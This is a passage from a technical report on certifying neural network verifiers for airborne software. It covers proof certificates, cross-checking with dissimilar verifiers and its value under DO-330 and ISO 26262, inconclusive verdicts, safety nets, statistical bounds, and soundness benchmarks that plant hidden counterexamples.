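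NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, also produces certificates, and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer developed a checker for them. Isac and colleagues compared NeuralSAT with PICID on ACAS Xu, the only benchmark where they could generate NeuralSAT's certificates. NeuralSAT verified 135 properties, taking 76 seconds on average, while PICID verified 110 on 16 cores. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's verdicts ended with an accepted certificate, compared with 98 of PICID's. NeuralSAT produced no certificate for 55, and the checker ran out of time or memory on 22.

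NeuralSAT's certificates also contain less detail, so checking them takes more computation. The checker repeatedly calls a floating-point MILP solver, and checking took 47 minutes on average. A competing team made the comparison and reported technical problems with the tool, so NeuralSAT's own developers might get better results. The dependence on a floating-point solver is a more serious problem for certification, because a project would have to justify trusting the solver as well as the checker.

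The fastest verifiers get much of their speed from linear bounds, which PICID doesn't use because proofs for them are more complicated. In simple cases, a certificate for linear bounds can be short. For the two-neuron network, it needs only the lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which settled the example without a split. Each ReLU has two straight pieces that meet at 0, so a checker can confirm each line by comparing it with its ReLU at −1, 0 and 1, then add the two lines to get the upper limit. A GPU could choose the lines, and its rounding wouldn't matter because the checker would test the lines the GPU produced.

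*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) produces a certificate of exact fractions at every propagation step and combines the certificates into a proof for the whole network. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one such certificate grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Both papers illustrate their methods with worked examples. The second makes no performance claims, so it doesn't show whether a checker could keep up with α,β-CROWN on a large image network.

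Another option is to write the verifier itself in a theorem prover and prove it correct, which makes certificates unnecessary. According to Isac and colleagues, Rocq-NN-Roll does this in Rocq, but it can only handle networks with a few neurons.

### Why certificates can grow exponentially

Each split can double the number of leaves, and the certificate needs multipliers for every leaf. A proof that depends on every combination of 20 ReLUs has about a million leaves, and one that depends on every combination of 40 has about a trillion. The average ACAS Xu certificate in the 2022 experiment had about 13,000 leaves, roughly as many as a full tree over 14 neurons. The networks have 300 neurons, but good bounds had removed almost all the other combinations.

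The size of a single leaf grows much more slowly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proves that a leaf never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. If a leaf stores one 8-byte multiplier per neuron, a certificate with 13,000 leaves would take roughly 31 MB for an ACAS Xu network and 5 GB for a network with 50,000 neurons, not counting lemmas. A disk can easily hold 5 GB, but a larger network will usually need more leaves too, and there are 1,000 reference images.

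Some true properties probably have no short certificate in any format, so a better format is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly (here, the counterexample). Isac and colleagues point out that if every "verified" verdict also had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, the corresponding class for "no" answers. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, but most researchers expect that they aren't.

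This describes the worst case, and certificates in practice often contain a lot of material the proof doesn't need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work backwards from each contradiction and remove the lemmas it doesn't need. For example, the first leaf of the two-neuron certificate needs the root lemma r₂ ≤ 1 but would not need a lemma that r₁ ≤ 1. Their best method made certificates 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to the verifier's running time. Even an 82% reduction makes a certificate less than six times smaller, and three more splits can cancel that by multiplying the number of leaves by eight.

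*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the verifier first replace the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original, then prove the property for the smaller network. The certificate contains that proof and a second proof that the replacement is valid. This could shorten certificates by much more than removing lemmas does, since a smaller network has fewer neurons to split. The method is still a work in progress, and the checker would need new rules for the second proof.

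## Cross-checking verdicts with a dissimilar verifier

If a project can't get proof certificates for its network, it can run a second verifier on the same problems and count a property as proved only when both tools return "verified". If one tool returns "violated", the engineers run its counterexample through the network to determine whether the violation is real. If either tool runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. The project accepts a false "verified" only when both tools make that error on the same problem.

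The idea comes from redundant systems. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs masks an error in any one version.

Cross-checking needs no new research, because most verifiers already read the same file formats. It also catches some errors that a proof checker misses, such as a misread weight, because the second verifier reads the network file independently.

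### Dissimilar tools in DO-330

Section 11.5 of DO-330 gives dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method of tool qualification, but doesn't state how much work a second tool saves. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) rejects that label because an alternative method is a different way to meet the objectives of a given tool qualification level (TQL). Using two tools changes the project's process, so the applicant has to reassess whether each tool needs qualification and at what level. The paper doesn't give the resulting levels.

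FAQ D.7, in an appendix to DO-330, covers using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The two tools must be unlikely to make the same error, and the FAQ describes two ways to achieve this. Separate staff can develop the tools in separate projects, or the tools can use different technical approaches, like checking the solution to an equation by another method.

The FAQ also warns that an applicant may need more development records to show independent development than to qualify the tool. University groups seldom have such records, so an applicant with two research verifiers would do better to argue that the verifiers are dissimilar because of their technical approaches, which the developers' papers describe.

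### Pothon's levels for two tools

Pothon works out the levels that DO-330 leaves open:

| Credit claimed | Software level | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 2 (other work dropped) | A and B | TQL-4 | Both at TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2 (other work dropped) | C and D | TQL-5 | One at TQL-5, one unqualified |
| Criterion 3 (only the automated check) | All | TQL-5 | One at TQL-5, one unqualified |

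A second tool reduces the required level only in the top row. To drop its noisy-image tests at level A, the runway project could qualify two verifiers at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. The two would have 28 objectives in total instead of 38, and none of the 28 requires records from the developers. Both verifiers would have to meet the same operational requirements, so the applicant could run most of the same tests on both.

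In the other rows, one tool still needs TQL-5, so adding a second does not reduce the qualification required. Pothon argues that unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used: "n x 0 = 0 for any n". On Pothon's reading, an applicant also could not exempt two verifiers from qualification by arguing that each verifies the other's output. That argument would be circular, because each exemption would depend on an unqualified tool.

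Two tools that rarely err, and err for different reasons, will very rarely err together, so the agreement of two unqualified tools is worth more than nothing. Pothon himself reports that some projects gained acceptance for two unqualified file-comparison tools. Such tools are so widely used that qualification tests would probably find nothing new, which isn't true of neural network verifiers. DO-254, the standard for airborne hardware, is also more flexible. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs*, applicants have to qualify a tool only if they can show neither an independent assessment of its output nor a relevant history of use.

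ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, sometimes lets a designer use two independent items at level B where a single item would need level A. Pothon argues that this doesn't apply to tools, because both items fly on the aircraft, whereas two tools affect only the process that produces one piece of software.

Pothon's table is one expert's reading. When he raised the subject in the forum, its members disagreed and withdrew the proposal for a paper. In the paper they published in 2017, they agree with him that dissimilar tools aren't an alternative method, but they omit his levels. Pothon advises applicants to put their argument in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and show it to the authority as early as possible. He also concludes that dissimilar tools generally have very little benefit. The one real saving is unavailable for neural networks until authorities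 accept them at levels A and B.

### Which verifiers would pass

Pothon's strict test for dissimilarity rules out tools that share code components such as libraries. Two tools written in the same language may also fail it because they share an interpreter or compiler. The test also requires that neither tool can alter the other's output, which a project can ensure by running them on separate machines.

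The table shows the results of this test for pairs of verifiers, based on their developers' descriptions, many of which Kaulen and colleagues collected. The descriptions rarely name the code that reads the ONNX file, so that code is inferred in the last column from the verifier's programming language. For instance, two MATLAB tools probably use the same MathWorks importer.

| Pair | Bounding library | External solver | Language | Model reader |
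|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | Shared (auto_LiRPA) | Both use Gurobi | Both Python | Probably shared |
| CORA and NNV | Separate | None named | Both MATLAB | Probably shared |
| α,β-CROWN and PyRAT | Separate | Both can use Gurobi | Both Python | Possibly shared |
| PyRAT and nnenum | Separate | Both can use Gurobi | Both Python | Possibly shared |
| α,β-CROWN and CORA | Separate | Only α,β-CROWN uses Gurobi | Python and MATLAB | Probably separate |
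| PyRAT and CORA | Separate | Only PyRAT can use Gurobi | Python and MATLAB | Probably separate |
| PyRAT and Marabou | Separate | Both can use Gurobi | Python and C++ | Possibly shared |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in 2025, clearly fail the test, and Zhou and colleagues traced identical false verdicts from both to a bug in auto_LiRPA. The other pairs of Python tools fail only on the strictest reading. A fault in the Python interpreter is much less likely to give two different programs the same false verdict than a fault in the library that computes their bounds. An authority might therefore accept a shared language if the libraries differ.

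PyRAT and CORA come closest to passing. Different institutes developed them in different languages, and PyRAT can run without Gurobi. But both use zonotopes, so the applicant would have to rely on their independent development. PyRAT and Marabou differ more in approach, and would also be a good pair if the applicant turned off Gurobi in both and checked how each parses the network. α,β-CROWN and CORA also use different methods, though both ran on Nvidia graphics processors in the competition. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers are converging on linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs, which will make it harder to find two strong tools with different approaches.

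Both tools in a pair must also be designed to prove the properties they report as verified. SobolBox, another competitor, relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "verified" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and an applicant would have to turn it off.

Every pair of verifiers shares the network file and the statement of the property. If an engineer enters the wrong region in that statement, both tools will correctly prove a claim other than the intended one.

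### How much agreement is worth

Suppose each verifier returns a false "verified" on 1 in 1,000 of the problems that have a counterexample. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same problem with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each tool's errors come from a shared cause, such as a common library, that always affects both. Write p for each tool's error rate and β for the shared fraction. The probability that both are wrong is approximately

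βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 9,900. Because a tenth of the failures are shared, the pair is about 100 times more likely to fail than if the two verifiers failed independently, and only about ten times less likely to fail than one verifier alone.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Both verifiers wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
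| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The pair is at most 1/β times as reliable as one tool. Once β reaches a few percent, removing a shared component helps much more than fixing bugs that affect only one verifier.

Tools with no code in common can still fail together, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose 1% of the problems are hard, and each verifier independently gets a tenth of those wrong and none of the rest. Each tool's overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but both are wrong on 1 in 10,000 problems (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). A shared cause behind a tenth of each tool's errors would produce about the same rate of joint failure.

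Results from the 2025 competition hint at this. SoundnessBench consists of problems designed to expose false verdicts. In their second count, which accepted near misses as counterexamples, the organisers marked 12 of NeuralSAT's "verified" verdicts on this benchmark as wrong, and 18 of CORA's. The two tools are written in different languages and use different bounding libraries. The totals don't show how many of the errors were on the same problems.

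Experiments on N-version programming give a better idea of how large β might be. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-launch decision program and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), running 48 versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Versions in different programming languages often failed on the same inputs, and many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

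Redundancy still helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. A vote can fail only if at least one of the three possible pairs of versions fails together, so an average pair must have failed together on at least 131/3, or about 44, inputs. That is 11% of a single version's failures, so a β of one tenth is not pessimistic. Verifiers could fail together less often, since their developers choose different algorithms, or more often if they share libraries.

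These rates are averages over many projects. A bug in how a verifier handles one type of layer may never affect most networks, but it could affect every problem for a network that contains that layer. If both verifiers have the bug and the runway network contains the layer, all 1,000 verdicts they agree on would be in doubt.

### The cost in coverage

Requiring agreement discards every proof that only one tool can complete. The table shows Kaulen and colleagues' counts of "verified" verdicts in the regular track of the 2025 competition. The last row shows the maximum number of verdicts on which each tool could have agreed with α,β-CROWN, calculated for each benchmark and then summed.

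| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 139 | 139 | 137 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 433 | 425 | 331 | 338 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 87 | 61 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 137 | 116 | 68 | 0 |
| All 16 benchmarks | 1,493 | 1,382 | 1,074 | 926 |
| Possible agreement with α,β-CROWN | – | 1,370 (92%) | 1,071 (72%) | 908 (61%) |

The true numbers may be lower, because two tools can prove equally many properties without proving the same ones. Requiring agreement with NeuralSAT loses the fewest proofs, but NeuralSAT is also the tool most similar to α,β-CROWN. For a network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, an applicant could choose a more dissimilar second tool and lose almost no proofs. The runway network has 4,096 inputs, between CIFAR-100's 3,072 and Tiny ImageNet's 9,408. On those two benchmarks, CORA proved nothing and PyRAT proved at most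 129 of the 237 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

An applicant can avoid this loss by using the second verifier only to help qualify the first. The second verifier could supply the expected verdicts for test networks too large to work out by hand. If it timed out, the applicant would lose some test cases but no proofs about the runway network. According to another paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, tools used to verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool need qualification themselves if nobody verifies their output. For a TQL-5 tool, Pothon argues that the second tool can remain unqualified if the authority agrees.

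### Credit under ISO 26262

Two unqualified verifiers could get credit under ISO 26262 that they would not get under Pothon's reading, because ISO 26262's tool error detection (TD) rating takes the cross-check into account. Each verifier solves the whole problem separately, so each can expose the other's false verdicts. If the project has high confidence in this cross-check, both tools are TD1 and therefore TCL1, and neither needs qualification.

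The project would still have to justify its high confidence in detecting errors. If the two verifiers share the cause of a tenth of the errors, the second catches about nine in ten of the first one's false verdicts. ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold, and a cautious assessor might call that medium confidence, which gives TD2 and TCL2. If both verifiers use the same model reader, they would stay at TD3 and TCL3 unless the project checks the reader separately.

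## Inconclusive verdicts and the case for claiming no credit

Qualified verifiers, proof checkers and second verifiers are all ways to get an authority to accept "verified" verdicts. A project can instead leave those verdicts out of its case. Its engineers run a verifier to find faults, repair them, and earn certification credit from the tests and reviews they would have done anyway.

### What a project gains without credit

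The engineers should run each counterexample on the aircraft's own computer with the software that will fly. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. A failure that appears on the aircraft's computer is real, even if the verifier has bugs. Because nobody relies on a "verified" verdict, the verifier needs no qualification in aviation and is classified as TCL1 in cars.

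The project can then choose its verifier on performance alone and replace it whenever a better one appears. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists vibecheck in second place. Its developers built the tool in two months with an AI coding assistant and would probably struggle to supply the development records for TQL-4, but a counterexample from vibecheck is as good as one from any other tool.

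At the lowest criticality, a project may not need credit for proofs. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) argue that ordinary tests and reviews can meet every level D objective. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. Nobody can trace its weights to individual functions, but level D doesn't require this because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level.

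In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried the approach on a hypothetical system that reads airport signs. They generated 500 images with a flight simulator, kept 30% for testing, and added about 50 frames from real taxiing videos. The network's precision exceeded 99%, against a requirement of 95%. The team judged its own compliance, and its robustness tests covered poor light and misleading objects but not tiny disturbances of an image. Engineers could use a verifier to search for those disturbances without changing the certification case.

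### Why a verifier gives up

An inconclusive verdict can have several causes, and each leaves the engineers knowing something different.

| Cause | What the engineers know about the region | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds | The computed set includes unacceptable outputs, which the network may never produce | Tighter bounds, splitting |
| Timeout | The verifier settled some cases and left others open | More time, a faster tool, a smaller region |
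| Out of memory | The same as for a timeout | A larger machine, smaller batches of cases |
| Unsupported layer | Nothing | Another verifier, or a network without that layer |

A verifier that times out can still leave useful partial results. If it splits on the inputs, each piece it finishes is a box in which the property holds, and the project can claim those boxes if the tool reports them. Splitting on neurons produces pieces with complicated shapes that are hard to describe in a requirement.

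Unsupported layers usually affect every problem for a network, so one missing feature can make 1,000 verdicts inconclusive. Such gaps are common among tools that verify a network's program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave such tools 900 seconds per problem. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the time limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds, because many tools rejected the problem. Extra time would not have helped with those, so a project should record the cause of each inconclusive verdict.

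### How often it happens

The share of inconclusive verdicts varies a great deal with the network and the tool:

| Problems | Verifier | Time limit | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | PyRAT | 116 s | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | α,β-CROWN | 45 s | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | α,β-CROWN | 45 s | 1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | α,β-CROWN | 45 s | 1.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | α,β-CROWN | 45 s | 5% |
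| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | α,β-CROWN | 100 s | About 32% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | α,β-CROWN | 100 s | At most 32% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | PyRAT | 100 s | 56% |

The four 45-second rows come from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The TaxiNet problems ran without a GPU, which may explain their higher rate.

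The α,β-CROWN figures for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are estimates based on the 2025 competition. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of 200 properties. The benchmark's designers had deliberately kept some problems with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, so about 32% were neither proved nor known to be violated. On Tiny ImageNet, the tool proved 137 of 200, and some of the other 63 were violated.

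Both estimates probably overstate what an ordinary project would see, because the designers made the benchmarks harder by removing the images that simple bound propagation could already verify. The number of unanswered problems also depends on the tool. On the regular track that year, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, PyRAT 2,092 and NNV 1,101, so NNV left at least 1,474 unanswered, including those in a benchmark it didn't enter.

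### One thousand regions

Suppose the runway project runs its verifier on all 1,000 reference images and gets 820 "verified" verdicts, 30 "violated" and 150 inconclusive. If the project claims no credit, it can use only the 30 counterexamples. If the verifier is qualified, the project can also claim that the label never changes in the 820 verified regions. The property therefore holds in at least 820 and at most 970 of the 1,000 regions (82% to 97%).

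Dropping the 150 inconclusive regions leaves 850 settled ones, and the property holds in 820 of those, or 96.5%. That rate would apply to all 1,000 regions only if about 145 of the 150 were safe, which is close to the best possible case.

| Share of the 150 that contain a counterexample | Regions where the property holds |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| 3.5%, as in the settled regions | 96.5% |
| 20% | 94.0% |
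| 50% | 89.5% |
| All | 82.0% |

The undecided regions are not a random sample. Suppose the verifier's lower limit on h(x) always falls 0.3 below the true minimum. It then proves every region where the minimum is above 0.3 and no others. The 150 undecided regions are those where the network is right by a small margin and all those with violations that the initial attack missed. An engineer would most expect trouble in these regions. But the attack has already removed the violations that are easy to find, which lowers the share of violations in the undecided group, so the counts alone can't show how many of the 150 contain one.

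*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves timed-out cases out of its statistics. Omitting 1% of cases can change a percentage by about one point at most, which is harmless when comparing methods. With 15% missing, a certification project should report all three counts and treat an inconclusive verdict as a failure to verify. If the project's plan requires the property to hold in at least 80% of the regions, the 820 proofs are enough. If the plan requires it in every region, the 30 counterexamples already show that the network fails.

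None of these percentages is a probability of failure in flight, because the engineers chose the 1,000 images and the camera will record others. The counts also apply to only one set of weights. If the engineers retrain the network to fix the 30 violations, they must rerun all 1,000 problems, since the new weights may break properties that held before.

### Dealing with the other 150

The simplest remedy is to give the tool more time. Competition limits are short because the organisers have to run every tool on every problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, the regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems and a total time budget of 132 hours, or about 141 seconds per problem. The original ACAS Xu proofs took anything from seconds to days. The runway project could give each of its 150 open problems a full day, which would take ten machines 15 days. But the work can grow exponentially, so some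 problems would probably still be open.

Engineers can also divide a region before running the verifier. Halving every input range gives 32 pieces for ACAS Xu's five inputs but 2^4096 for the runway network, so this suits only networks with few inputs. For images, engineers could reduce ε instead. A proof at half the original ε is still valid, but it covers only disturbances up to half the size.

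Testing can put an upper limit on the fraction of an undecided region that violates the property. If *N* random inputs from the region all pass, engineers can say with 95% confidence that this fraction is at most about 3/*N*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. To claim the 0.1% limit for all 150 regions at once with the same confidence, they would need about 8,000 tests in each, or 1.2 million in total. A network of this size can run that many quickly, but passing them all doesn't rule out a counterexample.

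A *runtime monitor* checks the network during operation and switches to a fallback when the evidence doesn't cover an input. For a network with five inputs, the monitor can check whether the current measurements lie in an unproved box. This wouldn't work for the runway camera, because a new image will almost never match one of the 150 reference images to within ε at every pixel. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest recording the range of each neuron's activation on normal images and raising an alarm when an activation falls outside its range. They list this among possible measures for levels A to C and say it needs further evaluation.

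Finally, the project can restrict the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the network may be used. Suppose 200 of the reference images show dusk, and 70 of these are verified, 20 violated and 110 inconclusive. Excluding dusk leaves 800 regions, of which 750 are verified, 10 violated and 40 inconclusive. The property now holds for between 93.75% and 98.75% of them. The aircraft must be able to recognise dusk and stop using the network. A restriction to "images that the verifier could settle" would be useless, because nobody could apply it in flight.

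### Safety nets

A *safety net* combines a network with a lookup table that holds the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. A small program checks the table first and uses the network only if the input isn't in it.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. The neural networks in these systems compress an existing table of correct advisories, so the team could run them at every point in the table and store each mistake.

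| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and table together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Even the downsampled horizontal table that these systems are meant to replace would need at least 4 GiB. Checking every point requires no verifier and cannot produce an inconclusive verdict. At the speeds the team measured on an ordinary processor, it would take under a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS.

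The method needs a complete table of correct answers, which exists for collision avoidance but not for runway images, because there are 256^4096 possible greyscale images with 4,096 pixels and 256 shades. The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. HCAS uses 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart on average, and the system rounds every real measurement to the nearest point. The original table-based systems interpolate between points instead. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the full standard for ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points per network, so a production system would be much larger.

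An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu used verifiers to cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They ran a fast incomplete verifier first and two slower ones on whatever it left undecided, then stored every unconfirmed box in the lookup table. An inconclusive verdict therefore increased memory use without reducing safety. However, the aircraft would rely on the network in every box marked "verified", so the project would need credit for those proofs.

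The program that builds a safety net's table generates part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 applies to the program unless somebody verifies the finished table. Verifying the table is fairly easy, because a separate program can compare the combined system with the original table at every point.

### Statistical bounds

For networks too large to verify, Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to certify an upper limit on the probability of failure. They use a method called RoMA, which needs only the network's outputs and so works with any kind of layer:

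1. Generate random disturbances of an image, up to size ε.
2. Run the network on each and record the highest score it gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, try to transform them so that they do.
4. Use the normal curve to calculate how often a wrong score would exceed a chosen threshold.

Suppose 1,000 samples give wrong scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so the normal curve puts the probability of failure at about one in a billion. Counting failures alone would support only the 3/*N* limit, or 0.3%. The difference comes from assuming that the curve stays normal far beyond any observed score. A network can have a small pocket of failures that breaks this assumption but contains none of the samples.

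Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are not always normally distributed, and that the method measures random disturbances, not deliberate attacks. They cite a comparison on small networks such as ACAS Xu, where RoMA came within 1% of the exact probability in under 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems. The comparison is good evidence that RoMA can estimate the probability of common failures, but little evidence that it can estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which aviation requires for the most critical functions.

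An extension called gRoMA averages the results over randomly chosen images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. Keeping that error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 images, while keeping it to 10⁻⁹ would take about 2 × 10¹⁸. The images must also be a fair sample of what the camera will see, which no formula can guarantee.

### Who pays for verification without credit

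The main objection to claiming no credit is commercial. Verification takes computing time and specialists, and somebody has to write the properties. If every test stays in the plan, this work is an extra cost, and a manager who is short of money can cut it without affecting certification. Airbus's unit proof replaced some testing, which gave the company a financial reason to keep using it.

Finding faults early saves money because retraining a network costs less before the certification tests than after them. But an adversarial attack finds many of the same faults with much less effort. A verifier mainly adds proof that no fault remains, and a project that claims no credit can't use that proof. Claiming credit also takes work. If a TQL-5 package takes 100 days, as in the earlier illustration, claiming credit saves time only when the proofs replace more than 100 days of other work.

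Replacing the proofs with other evidence is a harder problem. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA's guidance calls for evidence that a model is stable and robust across its whole operating domain, and that statistical testing alone can't provide it. Dmitriev and colleagues make a reasonable case that a project can do without proofs at level D. At level C and above, the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage apply, and the usual evidence for them is impossible to produce or nearly meaningless for a network. A project at those levels that gives up credit for its 820 proofs has to find other evidence about the regions they cover, and random tests and statistical bounds are much weaker for a camera image.

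## Testing verifiers against known answers and in competition

A project that wants credit for its 820 proofs has to show that the verifier's "verified" verdicts are right, and at TQL-5 most of the evidence comes from tests. People who would qualify an existing verifier think tests are enough, as they are for other verification tools, but those who would rather check proof certificates doubt that any set of tests can show that a verifier is sound. There is now some evidence on this question from problems that researchers built with known answers and from competitions that ran many verifiers on the same problems.

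### Why hard problems lack known answers

Testing a verifier requires an expected result, which a person can work out only for a tiny network. For a larger network, a counterexample shows that the property does not hold. If nobody has found one, the usual way to learn whether the property holds is to run a verifier, which is the kind of program being tested.

Benchmark designers often make this worse by removing easy problems. When the α,β-CROWN team built VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark, it removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 random starting points found a counterexample, and every image that simple bound propagation could verify. Hardly any of the remaining problems has a known counterexample, so a verifier that returned "verified" for all of them would look excellent, as Marabou briefly did in 2023. The designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

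Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester avoids the difficulty by starting from logic puzzles. Each problem in his SAT ReLU benchmark begins as a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. Manino generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, then translated each into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

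Two small expressions show how such a translation can work, where 0 means false and 1 means true. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when the clause above fails and 0 for every other choice. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and is positive in between, so a network can use it to reject fractional inputs. The benchmark tests both whether a verifier can prove true properties and whether it wrongly claims to prove false ones. But every network in the benchmark has a single, fully connected hidden layer, so the benchmark can't expose a bug in the code for convolutional layers.

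ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a check that needs no expected verdict. As Ladner and colleagues describe, it runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with the bounds it computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if the final verdict is right. The check wouldn't reveal a bug that makes the search skip a case, because the bounds for the other cases would still be correct.

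### How SoundnessBench hides a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues plant counterexamples in networks during training. These have to be very hard to find, because most verifiers start with a quick attack, and if it finds the counterexample, the verifier never runs the search that the test is meant to examine.

Each example is a random list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, with a random label of 0 or 1. The team chose 20 examples for each network and defined a region around each one by letting every number change by up to ε, which was 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of these regions, the team picked a random point near a corner, where every number has changed by at least 98% of ε, to become the counterexample. The other ten regions have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every problem has a counterexample.

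Training has two parts, which pull against each other:

- The network must give each planted point the wrong label. The penalty for a point is max(0, right score − wrong score + 0.01), so it disappears once the wrong label leads by 0.01. The usual training penalty would keep widening the lead, which makes the point easier for an attack to find.
- The network must label the rest of each region correctly. An attack searches for mislabelled points, and training corrects the network on them. Correcting one point often undoes earlier corrections, so the team trained on the points from the last 300 rounds together.

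Both the new penalty and the use of earlier attack points in training were necessary. In experiments on small convolutional networks, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden with the new penalty, compared with at most 1.2 with the usual one. None stayed hidden when training used only the latest attack points.

After 5,000 rounds of training, the team ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and a much stronger attack with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps. It removed every planted counterexample that these attacks found, which left 206 of the 260 in its 26 networks. The remaining counterexamples lie in tiny regions. In the two networks where the team measured this, changing each input by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right label.

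The networks have nine designs, including convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. They are deliberately small because verifiers often time out on larger ones, and a timeout exposes no bugs.

### The false verdicts it exposed

The team tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. The counts below follow from the percentages it reports.

| Verifier | False "verified" verdicts | Where they occurred |
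|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Two networks with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Two vision transformers (19) and a network with tanh activations (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

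An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average at each position. The auto_LiRPA library, which computes bounds for the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated the window as if it always moved by its own width. Over the values 0, 0 and 1, a window of two values gives averages of 0 and 0.5 if it moves one position at a time, but only 0 if it moves two. When a network's window moved by a distance other than its width, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

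Marabou's developers suspected that its interaction with Gurobi led to the false verdicts, but nobody has identified the exact cause. The 2024 version returned no false verdicts, but it can't read vision transformers, which accounted for 19 of the earlier 29.

PyRAT's clean record is less impressive because the tool rarely returned "verified", so it had few opportunities to be wrong. It can't read the vision transformers either. Across all the networks it could read, it verified 34 of the 240 problems without a planted counterexample, and none of the 40 on the average pooling networks. A test set should therefore also measure how many true properties a tool can prove.

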